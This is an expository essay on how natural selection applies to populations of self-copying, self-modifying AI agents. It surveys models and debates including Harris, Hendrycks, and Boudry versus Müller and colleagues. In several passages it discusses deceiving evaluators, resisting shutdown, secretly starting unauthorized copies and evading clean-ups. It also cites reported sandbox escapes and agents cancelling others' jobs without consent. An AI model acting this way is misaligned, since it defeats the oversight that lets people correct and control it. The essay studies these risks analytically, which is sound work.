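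Clonal interference, the competition between lineages that carry different improvements, does not generally limit adaptation when agents can combine those improvements. If one agent has found a better prompt and another a better tool, a third can use both. Improvements still compete if they do not work together, as can happen with two different rounds of fine-tuning on the same weights. Ten separate improvements make 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, so testing them can become the new limit.

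### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930, connects the speed of adaptation to the variation in a population. In the version that Harris derives for separate generations, the change in average fitness without mutation is

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

where f is the number of offspring, f̄ its average and Var(f) its variance. This is the Price equation with fitness as the trait and a transmission term of zero. In the flask from the first section, half of the bacteria leave 1.8 descendants and half leave 2.2. The average is 2, the variance 0.04, and the predicted rise 0.02. In the next generation the stronger kind makes up 55 percent of the population, so the average is indeed 2.02.

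A variance is never negative, so without mutation average fitness cannot fall. Mutation adds the transmission term, and the guarantee disappears. If copying errors lowered the fitness of the bacteria's offspring by 0.03 on average, fitness would fall by 0.01 although selection was working as before. (George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher had meant only the part of the change that selection causes. On that reading mutation does not contradict the theorem, but the theorem no longer says whether fitness will rise.)

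Selection uses up the variance in fitness, and Desai and Fisher point out that without new mutations a population would soon consist only of its fittest type and stop adapting. For agents that redesign themselves, the transmission term can be larger than the selection term and can be positive or negative, so the theorem doesn't predict how fast they will adapt.

### Harris's tree of designs

In Harris's model of AIs that design their successors, each program has fixed probabilities of producing particular successors. The model also assumes that designs never recur, which Harris justifies by the number of possible programs. The number that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. People control fitness, the computing power they give to each program's descendants, but not which successors a program proposes.

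The fittest program does not necessarily win in this model, because its successors may be poor. Harris therefore measures the long-run success of a program by its lineage exponent,

g = lim Z(t)^(1/t) as t → ∞

where Z(t) is the number of its descendants after t generations. Since the lineage multiplies by its average fitness in each generation, the exponent is the geometric mean of those averages over time.

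Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is twice as large as B's. After three generations, B's lineage is larger, by 3.4 to 3, and after ten it makes up 95 percent of the combined population. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes all the descendant's offspring. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit. The first program has a fitness of 1 and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5, and later steps halve in size each time. The first program and its fitter successor both have a lineage exponent of 2, a fitness that their descendants approach but never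 reach. The weaker successor has an exponent of 1. All its descendants have a fitness below 1, so its lineage dwindles and its share of the population shrinks to nothing. The weaker successor's share also shrinks to nothing at every later branching, so only the line that always takes the fitter successor keeps a lasting share.

Fitness rises in that tree because every program has a fitter successor. Suppose instead that a program with fitness f has successors with fitnesses of 0.9f and 0.7f. Selection still favours the better successors, but it can act only on designs that exist, and every new design is worse than its parent. After ten generations, even the fittest new program has only 35 percent of the first one's fitness. Harris adds that a temporary decline might be necessary to reach a better design, so falling fitness does not prove that a lineage will fail.

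### Locked copies

Average fitness in this model approaches the highest reachable value, f*, if f* is finite and every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which only ever clones itself. Harris calls the second condition η-locking.

The proof compares how fast locked and unlocked programs multiply. Suppose η is 0.1 and the maximum fitness, f*, is 2. An unlocked program with a fitness of 2 leaves at most 1.8 unlocked offspring per generation, while a locked copy of it leaves 2 offspring, all of them locked. After 50 generations, the locked line has grown about 190 times as much as the unlocked one. The same reasoning works for every fitness just below f*, so fit locked lines eventually displace everything else, even if no program ever reaches f* exactly.

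Exact copying makes locking easy, since an operator only has to keep running an old version unchanged. But the theorem gives no time limit, so a population may take arbitrarily long to find an excellent design that is reachable only through a rare sequence of changes. The theorem also assumes that a locked copy keeps its fitness, but an old agent may do worse when its tasks or tools change.

Harris treats the population as divisible into arbitrarily small shares, so a fixed fraction η of the offspring is always locked. In a real population, a new design may start as a single agent. If it leaves two offspring and η is 0.01, there is a 98 percent chance that neither is locked. Even a locked copy with a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading from a single agent by its own reproduction. The 2s rule therefore applies to good designs that nobody saves and distributes.

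Harris acknowledges that the model also leaves out communication between AIs, strategic behaviour and the merging of code. Communication could speed up adaptation, because a useful part of a program could move to another branch of the tree before its own lineage had taken over. It could also spread harmful parts. With merging, a program could have several parents, and the theorems about separate lineages would no longer apply in their current form.

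If fitness has no upper limit, locking guarantees much less. Average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values from time to time, but a large share of the population can repeatedly have a fitness of zero. Harris leaves open whether the average can also keep returning to low values.

### Usefulness and deception in Harris's model

High fitness means only that people give a program's descendants a lot of computing power. To connect fitness with usefulness, Harris assigns each program a utility, the benefit or harm it brings to people, and adds the utilities up. If average utility is a continuous and bounded function of fitness, and the conditions for locking are met, expected utility converges to its value at the highest fitness. That value may still be low if people reward the wrong qualities.

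The result may not hold if a single program can do unlimited harm. Suppose that in a population of a million, all but one program contribute 10 units of utility each, and the last one destroys a billion. The average utility is then about −990, although nearly all programs are close to the highest fitness. The number of agents that perform well is therefore a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

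Harris also considers what happens when deceiving human evaluators gets a program more computing power. Fitness is then the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from real capability and one from deception. If capability can contribute at most 5 and deception at most 3, only programs with the most of both reach the maximum fitness of 8. Under locking and bounded fitness, the population therefore converges on maximum capability and maximum deception.

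The conclusion depends on deception being rewarded. If evaluators caught deception often enough that it lowered fitness on balance, selection would favour honesty by the same theorem. It is also doubtful that the two qualities are independent, since a more capable AI might deceive more skilfully. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people, but AIs could still benefit from gaming the tests.

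### Growth regret and three ways to adapt

Harris's theorems describe where a population ends up, and Lo and Zhao calculate how quickly it gets there in a much simpler model. Individuals choose between two actions, only one of which leads to offspring in each generation. The first action succeeds with probability p, and the outcome is the same for everyone in that generation. If all individuals chose the action more likely to succeed, the whole lineage would die out the first time it failed. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if a share p of its members chooses the first action.

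If the share is f instead, the lineage loses some of its potential growth. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6 while a lineage keeps its old share of 0.4, its growth regret is 0.081. It therefore shrinks by about 8 percent per generation relative to a well-adapted lineage.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which a population can recover from such a change. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed, and a lineage that already has the right behaviour displaces the rest. In Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns. It closes a fraction λ of its distance to the best behaviour in each generation, and its offspring inherit the progress. In agent-directed evolution, the badly adapted lineage also produces n variants of itself before learning and keeps the best. Each variant closes a random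 fraction of the distance, up to a limit ρ that is smaller for harder problems.

The table gives the average number of generations for growth regret to fall to a given share of its starting value. One individual in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour, λ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5.

| Remaining regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
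| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

In this example, Darwinian evolution removes about 15 percent of the remaining regret per generation in the long run, and Lamarckian evolution removes 19 percent. Most of the difference in the table arises at the start, because the well-adapted lineage takes more than 100 generations to become common. This delay grows with the logarithm of the lineage's initial rarity, just as a sweep takes longer in a larger population. Learning avoids the delay and works even if no agent has the right behaviour at first.

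Agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian evolution in this model. Lamarckian evolution beats Darwinian evolution in the long run only if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the growth regret just after the change. In the example, this threshold is 0.078. Slow learning can even delay adaptation, because it makes the lineages more alike and so weakens selection between them. With a λ of 0.01, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations to reach 1 percent, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution. Search can make up for slow learning. With a ρ of 0.5, a single variant per generation is more than enough to beat Darwinian evolution in this example, whatever λ is.

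### The return on more search

Lo and Zhao measure speed by the adaptation rate, κ. In the long run, regret shrinks by a factor of e^(−κ) per generation. In the best case, where ρ is 1 and a single variant can come arbitrarily close to the best behaviour, n variants raise κ by

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

which grows like 2 ln(n). One variant adds 2, ten add 5.9 and a hundred add 10.4. Increasing the search tenfold therefore adds a roughly constant amount, about 4.6 once n is large. The reason resembles the one for large asexual populations. Most attempts go to waste because only the best one counts, and the best of many attempts improves slowly as their number grows.

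On harder problems, the gain is at most −2 ln(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.5, one variant adds 0.61 and an unlimited number adds only 1.39.

The best number of variants also depends on the resources each one uses. Suppose that a variant uses a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, and that λ is 0.1. To adapt with the fewest resources, an agent should make nine variants per generation if ρ is 1, five if ρ is 0.5 and three if ρ is 0.2. If it can test its variants in parallel, it adapts faster with every additional one. If it has to test them one after another, and time rises in proportion to resources used, the number that uses the fewest resources is also the fastest.

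These speeds are optimistic because the model assumes that every variant is an improvement and that the evaluator always recognizes the best one. In the tests of self-modification described earlier, many changes were harmful, and only a few percent of AIDE²'s rewrites earned a better grade. If 5 percent of variants helped and the evaluator rejected the rest, a hundred variants would add 4.4 instead of 10.4 to the adaptation rate in the best case. With 20 variants per generation, there would be a 36 percent chance that none helped.

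Progress is also easy to define in the two-action world because behaviour is a single number that is either too high or too low, whereas an agent with many skills can improve one and damage another. The model also doesn't allow one lineage to copy another's solution. Sending the right behaviour to everyone would amount to a λ of 1 and finish the adaptation in one generation. Finally, λ and ρ stay constant, so the model doesn't account for further improvements becoming harder or for the possibility that better agents search better. The ranking of the three mechanisms is more likely to apply to real agents than the generation counts are.

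### Searching towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao's last theorem is the result mentioned earlier, that more search only brings agents to a wrong target sooner. The agents approach the evaluator's target as fast as they would have approached the right one. Their regret as measured by the evaluator goes to zero, but their true regret settles at a positive value that depends only on how far the target is from the best behaviour.

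Natural selection can correct the error if some lineage has kept the right behaviour, but it may take a long time. Suppose the best share is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.55. Agents that reach the target lose only 0.5 percent of their growth per generation, so a better lineage that starts with one member in 10,000 needs about 1,800 generations to become as numerous as they are. The agents come close to the wrong target within about ten generations. A larger error would reduce their growth more, so selection would correct it sooner.

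This correction works in the model because reproduction depends on real success, not on the evaluator. If an operator uses the same flawed test to decide which agents get computing power, selection favours the wrong behaviour too. To find such an error, the operator needs evidence from outside the test, such as whether the agents' work succeeds in actual use.

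## Deciding how much natural selection still shapes the population

A trait can spread through a population of agents because its carriers leave more copies or because other agents rewrite themselves to acquire it. The Price equation separates these effects into a selection term for the extra copies and a transmission term for the rewriting, so an analyst with records of who copied whom can measure both. This separation also helps with a current dispute over whether natural selection will make AI agents selfish.

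### Splitting one change

Suppose that 10 percent of the agents are variant B and the rest are variant A. B leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that A leaves, and half of the new A copies then rewrite themselves as B. If B scores 1 and A scores 0, the average score is B's share of the population. The average number of copies is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02, so B's relative fitness is 1.2/1.02, or 1.176, and A's is 0.980. The two terms are

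selection: 0.1 × 1.176 − 0.1 = 0.018

transmission: 0.9 × 0.980 × 0.5 = 0.441

Selection adds 1.8 percentage points and rewriting adds 44.1, so selection accounts for about 4 percent of the change. The table extends the example by two generations.

| Generation | B at the start | Added by selection | Added by rewriting | B at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.8 points | 44.1 points | 55.9% |
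| 2 | 55.9% | 4.4 points | 19.8 points | 80.2% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 2.7 points | 8.5 points | 91.5% |

(Figures are rounded.)

Selection alone would have needed 25 generations to bring B this far.

The split is a way of accounting for the change, and the two terms influence each other. Selection adds 4.4 points in the second generation because rewriting has already made B common; without any rewriting, it would have added 2.0. The split also depends on when rewriting happens. If the A agents rewrite themselves before they copy, rewriting adds 45 points in the first generation and selection adds 4.5.

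The result also depends on what the analyst treats as the replicator. Suppose the A agents install a file taken from B agents instead of working out the change themselves. An analyst who counts agents still assigns the 44 points to transmission. An analyst who counts files finds that the B file has multiplied 5.7-fold while the A file has halved, and assigns the whole rise to selection. The records therefore have to show where each change came from.

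When agents improve themselves quickly, the differences that selection acts on can disappear. In the example by Lo and Zhao, inherited learning removed nearly all the lost growth within 22 generations. Their formulas imply that the lineage that was well adapted from the start typically grows from 0.01 to only 0.015 percent of the population in that time. Nearly all the improvement comes from learning, because the other agents catch up before the better lineage can replace them.

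### Yudkowsky's conditions for cumulative selection

The programmer Perry Metzger predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely, as long as resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that this leaves out how strong the selection would be. In the Price equation, the effect of selection depends on covariance, which is small when the variants differ little, even if the correlation is perfect. If B left 1.0002 copies instead of 1.2, selection would add 0.0018 points in the first generation instead of 1.8.

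Yudkowsky's main example is a nanodevice, an imagined machine that builds copies of itself from atoms. Its designers could encrypt its instructions so that a single flipped bit would scramble all of them, and every device would pass on the original text. An assembly error might still reproduce itself, as prions (misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold) do. If such an error cut the time per copy from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, the devices carrying it would need 100 million generations, or about 3,200 years of uninterrupted copying, to double their numbers relative to the rest. But the descendants of a single device, doubling each generation, would use up every atom in the visible universe in fewer than 270 generations. After that, new devices could appear only as old ones disappeared, and durable devices might rarely disappear.

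Yudkowsky concludes that complex adaptations evolve only if seven conditions are all met at once. The table applies these conditions to a population of many copies of one model and to a population of several different models competing for the same computers.

| Condition | Many copies of one model | Several competing models |
|---|---|---|
| Things that replicate | Met | Met |
| Substantial variation in characteristics | Absent from the weights, possible in prompts and memory | Met |
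| Substantial variation in reproduction | Only if prompts or memory affect copying | Likely, since operators drop models that do poorly |
| Lasting correlation between the two | Weak if agents keep editing their files | Depends on whether operators keep the same criteria |
| Accurate heredity over many generations | Exact for weights, poor for summarized memories | Exact within a model, partial between a model and its successor |
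| Frequent births of a large part of the population | Depends on how often agents restart or copy themselves | Depends on how often operators reassign computers |
| All of the above over many generations | Not met for the weights | Doubtful, because new releases replace the competitors |

The argument holds for the weights of many copies of one model. If all agents have the same weights, no trait that the weights determine can covary with reproduction. Yudkowsky makes a related point about an imaginary gene that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene does not become more common, because it helps carriers and non-carriers equally. Likewise, a trait that helps every copy of a model multiply can make the population enormous without changing its make-up.

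When there are several models, selection can favor some over others but produces little that is new. Picking the best of eight models supplies only three bits of information. Yudkowsky gives the example of corporations, which differ and compete but pass on too little of their character for the effects of selection to accumulate.

### When one step of selection is enough

A commenter on the essay accepted the conditions for complex adaptations but pointed out that simple changes can also do harm. For example, nanodevices might multiply until a separate circuit stops them. If one device loses that circuit, its descendants keep multiplying after the others have stopped. The commenter also cited a case from the economist Robin Hanson, in which a rare type of space colonist that uses up resources fastest eventually dominates the frontier.

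Suppose a million agents obey a limit on copying and one does not. If that one and its descendants double daily, they outnumber the rest after 20 days. This requires only one variant that reproduces faster, with no further mutations. Exact copying doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the harmful variant as faithfully as the original.

The reply applies to both populations. Among copies of one model, the exception could be an agent with an altered prompt or memory file, and among several models, it could be a rare model whose developer never set a limit. The essay's argument therefore gives us good reason to doubt that exact copiers will evolve elaborate new abilities, but only weak reason to consider them safe.

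In another exchange in the comments about how such variants arise, a reader asked why designers should encrypt the instructions when a simple checksum would catch errors. The answer was that a device with a broken checksum routine might still work and would copy itself without checking for errors, whereas a device with a broken decryption routine could not read its instructions.

### Hendrycks's case for selfish traits

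Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects the most influential AI agents to be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks supports the claim that selection will operate with three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks counts even a model trained from scratch as resembling earlier ones if its developers reuse a successful design or data set.

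Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to be selfish. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. An agent deeply involved in a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to stay in use. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to adopt such agents because their rivals will, although unprecedented coordination could prevent this.

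Lewontin's conditions show that there is some selection, but not how much, which was Yudkowsky's question. Hendrycks argues that AI could go through millions of generations in a human lifetime. But if the copies are exact, extra generations only use up the existing variation faster. If agents change themselves thousands of times an hour, as Hendrycks also imagines, most of the change belongs in the transmission term.

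The definition of selfishness is wide enough to include an AI that takes over somebody's job. Selection favours selfishness in this sense almost by definition, because it favours whatever spreads. It matters more whether particular traits, such as deception or resistance to being switched off, lead to more copies.

Among many copies of one model, selection can spread such traits only through files that differ between copies, such as prompts and memories. The argument is stronger for several competing models. If companies move computing power from cautious models to reckless ones that earn more, the covariance between recklessness and reproduction is positive. With the 20 percent advantage from the worked example, a reckless model would grow from 10 to 90 percent of the population in 24 rounds. At one round a month, that would take two years. Developers would probably have released new models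 long before then, so the outcome would depend at least as much on how they trained those models as on selection.

### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover both selective breeding and blind selection in the wild, but Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness is based on selection in the wild. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and dogs that attack people often die or never breed. Lewontin's conditions hold for these dogs, yet selection has made them less selfish.

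Boudry and Friederich build on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that being Darwinian is a matter of degree. A typical Darwinian case has accurate but imperfect copying, many small random variations, and inheritance from one or two parents. In AI development, by contrast, developers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from one another, so family trees become tangled. Somebody with foresight also decides which systems survive, and Boudry and Friederich consider this guidance of selection more important than the guidance of variation.

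Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it regains that control. Domesticated animals and AIs can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and could breed AI for war. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copy themselves and compete without human supervision would be a grave danger.

The comparison with dogs assumes that breeders find and remove enough of the dangerous individuals. If a selfish variant leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 of the others and developers delete a share d of its copies, it still spreads as long as

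1.2 × (1 − d) > 1

so they have to delete more than one-sixth of them in every generation. If they delete only 10 percent, the variant eventually takes over. If they retrain that 10 percent into the ordinary variant instead, the selfish one levels off at 40 percent, because each retrained agent strengthens the competition. To eliminate it by retraining, they would also have to reach more than one-sixth.

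People can also select for a trait without noticing it. Boudry and Friederich cite Darwin, who called this unconscious selection. Hendrycks's example of the agent that is hard to switch off fits this description. Each decision to keep the agent may be sensible, but agents that resist removal accumulate even though nobody wants them. Human control of reproduction therefore prevents an unwanted trait from spreading only if people can detect the trait and act on it.

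Boudry and Friederich consider whether market competition could have such unintended results. They answer that aviation and nuclear energy became safer under competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They acknowledge that AI has a wider range of uses than either technology and that its inner workings are harder to understand. These differences weaken the comparison considerably, since an airline's customers can see a crash, but a company may never find out that its agent misled it.

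Their case is strongest when one developer controls many copies of a single model, because it can retrain the model and replace every copy. When several developers have different models, each controls only its own, and a cautious developer may lose computing power to a less cautious one.

### Breeders, ecosystems and directed change

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral populations.

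Unlike Boudry and Friederich, they think directed variation speeds up evolution. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The biologist Rob Brooks writes on Stuff South Africa that they suggest a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find and incorporate code for them. Bacteria similarly take up useful genes from other species, but without predicting which ones they need.

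Both views of directed variation can be right. In the worked example, rewriting reduced selection to a small share of the total change but more than doubled what selection added in the second generation. Directed change strengthens selection when it makes a rare variant common or gives agents different abilities, and weakens it when it makes all agents alike. It also matters why agents revise themselves. A breeder scenario includes agents that do so to score well on their developer's test, but not agents that do so to obtain more computers.

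Most real populations will probably combine the two scenarios, and the analyst can use the selection term to measure how much each contributes. Because covariances add, the analyst can split fitness into copies that people start and copies that agents start without permission. Suppose operators dislike variant B and start only 0.9 copies of each B agent, compared with 1.0 of each A agent, but each B agent secretly starts another 0.3. B again leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 of A. The operators' choices lower B's share by 0.9 points and the secret copies raise it by 2.6, for the same net rise of 1.8 points found earlier, so B spreads even though the operators select against it.

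### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry criticized the paper in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and in a shorter letter to PNAS. In the essay, Boudry quotes the paper's objections to the comparison with domestic animals and answers them.

One objection is that breeders select cattle or maize for traits that don't affect how easy they are to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that gives people control over other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence about agents, though, because they can only choose moves on a board, while agents can run code and send messages.

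Another objection is that nobody controls the copying of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Müller and colleagues compare the many users, hobbyists and competitors who select among these models to an ecology. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without a common plan, and argues that their varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will converge on selfishness. This argument is persuasive for traits that only some users want, but less so for traits that keep an agent running whatever its users want, since those could spread in every branch at once.

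Boudry also disputes that current research is approaching an ecosystem. The paper cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding agent described earlier, as a step in that direction. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which of its agents reproduce. In Tierra, by contrast, small programs compete for memory and processing time without human-set goals, and parasites and arms races have evolved among them. Tierra runs in a closed environment, but its selection is much closer to the kind Müller and colleagues fear.

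The two sides agree that a feral population would be hard to remove. An incomplete clean-up favours agents that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If each clean-up spares 1 percent of ordinary agents and 2 percent of a variant that hides better, the ratio of the variant to ordinary agents doubles each time. A variant that began as one agent in a thousand would make up about half of the survivors after ten clean-ups. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and their detectors, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

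A reader of the essay added that feral dogs remain friendlier than wolves because their ancestors were domesticated. Such inheritance would last longer in AI, because a feral model that copied its weights exactly would keep the traits it got from training until it or someone else changed those weights.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong as well, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. The arithmetic supports the point about tests, since a model that passes 10,000 of them without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1 in 3,300, or some 300 failures in a million uses. But this would be a danger even without any evolution.

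The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not result from evolution but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible. They call for precaution and immediate regulation because the consequences could include the collapse of society.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that the precautionary principle does not account for the benefits lost by giving up a technology. He notes that dog breeders, too, judged animals by behaviour for thousands of years without understanding their genes. He also doubts that language models deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's survival does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. That may not always be true. If a language model passes its developer's tests by misleading the developer, its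 release depends on the deception, as in Harris's model.

Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and expects some AIs to go feral eventually. The dispute is mostly about how soon that will happen and how bad it would be. His description of present AI as domesticated fits the evidence better, since people still decide which models to train and release. But Anthropic's October 2026 tests showed that the ability to copy is no longer much of a barrier, so his description could soon be outdated.

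### Measurable thresholds

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to enforce without a way to tell which one a system belongs to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist from one version to the next
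- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as tests, user engagement, profits or the evasion of controls
- whether it has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud services

Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, an agent that revises its prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. The agent persists and varies, but it never copies itself, so it isn't a population. Selection also requires copying, with some variants copied more often than others. Tierra shows that selection doesn't require access to the outside world, but such access could let an evolving population spread beyond its operators' control.

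They also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and model merges. If these records include the number of copies each version left and who started them, they contain the data needed to apply the Price equation. Two of the thresholds that Rana and Singh suggest prohibit unsupervised self-deployment and autonomous acquisition of cloud computing. The others require safeguards, such as sandboxed execution, agent variants that developers can revoke, and shutdown tests. These rules do not measure how strong selection is once somebody has broken them, but the following measurements would help to do that.

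| What to measure | Result that favours Hendrycks or Müller and colleagues | Result that favours Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts new copies | Agents start a growing share without permission | People start or approve practically all of them |
| Further copies made by each unauthorized copy | More than one on average, over several generations | Fewer than one, so escaped lineages die out |
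| Copies left by deceptive agents or agents that resist shutdown | More than equally capable agents leave | Fewer, because developers retrain or withdraw them |
| Traits of models bred for different users | The same selfish traits spread in all of them | Traits diverge according to what users want |
| Agents that survive a clean-up | Harder to detect each time | No harder to detect than before |

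When the population consists of many copies of one model, the analyst should first compare checksums to see which inherited files differ. It also helps to compare periods when agents could edit those files with periods when they could not. A trait that keeps spreading while editing is off is spreading by selection.

When several models compete, the analyst should record why operators move computers from one model to another. If they switch because a model does better work, and its selfish traits don't contribute to that, those traits may be spreading only because the model is, and developers could remove them without making it less competitive. If the model gets more computers because of those traits, removing them would make it less competitive, and developers under pressure may leave them in.

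A reader of Boudry's second essay cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked Hugging Face. Incidents like this show what agents can do, but they support neither side of the debate over selection. To show selection, an observer would have to follow the agents' copies for several generations and find that some variants left more descendants than others.

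## Predicting conflict and shared weaknesses among identical copies

Population genetics predicts that clones will cooperate, because they share their genes, and that a single disease can kill most of them, because they share their weaknesses. Copies of an AI model have exactly the same weights, so they are more alike than an animal's cells, which pick up mutations as they divide. The prediction about shared weaknesses is therefore especially accurate for AI agents, but the prediction about cooperation is not.

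### Why clones cooperate

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how selection can favour a trait that costs its carrier offspring. A gene that makes animals help one another can spread if the animals they help also carry it. Under Hamilton's rule, the trait spreads when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, the probability that they share the gene through common descent. For full siblings r is 1/2, so a helper that gives up one offspring has to gain its sibling more than two. For clones r is 1, and *b > c* is enough, as *The Meaning of Death*, a review about single-celled parasites, notes for infections by a single clone.

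The rule explains why most cells in an animal's body can give up reproduction. A skin cell has no descendants in the next generation, but the egg and sperm cells it supports carry the same genes. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, add that relatedness counts only at the gene that controls the trait. When a mutation first appears in one cell, no other cell carries it, so r is 0 for that gene even if the rest of the genome is identical. Cheats among clones usually arise this way. In chronic lung infections, for instance, *Pseudomonas* bacteria secrete molecules that collect iron for all of them. Mutants that stop secreting these molecules save the resources needed to make them, still get the iron, and spread quickly.

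Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested the theory on a fungus. Colonies could fuse in eight lines, which let a mutant live off its neighbours, but not in eight others, where each colony depended on its own growth. After 31 rounds, spore production had fallen in all the fusing lines, to a third of its starting level on average, but had not changed significantly in the others. When they crossed cheats with the original strain, half of the offspring cheated, as expected if a single mutation was responsible.

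If cheats could arise only through copying errors, a population of verified copies would have none.

### Relatedness between copies of a model

Hamilton's rule describes how selection changes a population, so it needs at least two variants. The formula for relatedness that Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, discuss makes this visible:

R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

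Here Q is the probability that helper and recipient share the gene, and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. If two clones each make up half of the population, Q̄ is 0.5, and Q and R are both 1 between members of the same clone. If everyone is identical, Q and Q̄ are both 1, R is undefined (0/0), and selection can neither favour nor oppose helping.

An animal's cells cooperate because, over many generations, selection favoured animals whose cells cooperated well. Copies of an AI model have no such history, so their behaviour towards one another depends mostly on how developers trained the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models' cooperation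 rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent, and the best predictor of a model's rate was the company that made it.

The rule also counts copies of the gene, whereas an agent's goal may refer to something else. Two copies with the same weights that book appointments for different users may both need the same three o'clock slot. *The Pando Problem*, an essay named after a grove of aspens that is a single plant, points out that either a single conversation or all the running copies of a model can count as the individual. A goal such as "keep myself running" means something different in each case.

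Suppose a copy can give up one hour of computing so that another copy gains two. With relatedness r = 1, Hamilton's rule favours the gift, but the gift may not serve the agent's goal.

| What the agent's goal refers to | Does the goal favour the gift? |
|---|---|
| The spread of its weights | Yes, if computing helps them spread |
| A result that both copies are working towards | Yes |
| Its own task | No, unless the other copy's work helps with it |
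| Its own user | No, unless the user benefits or would agree |
| Its own continued operation | No, unless it counts the other copy as itself |

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved only 30 percent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

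Much of the loss came from poor coordination, not open conflict. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In another setting, agents competed to get software fixes into a release. Opus 5 teams delivered 81 percent of the possible value, and about 97 percent once the agents knew the release manager's priorities. A common goal therefore removed most of the shortfall, although the agents had the same weights all along.

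### Cooperation through similar reasoning

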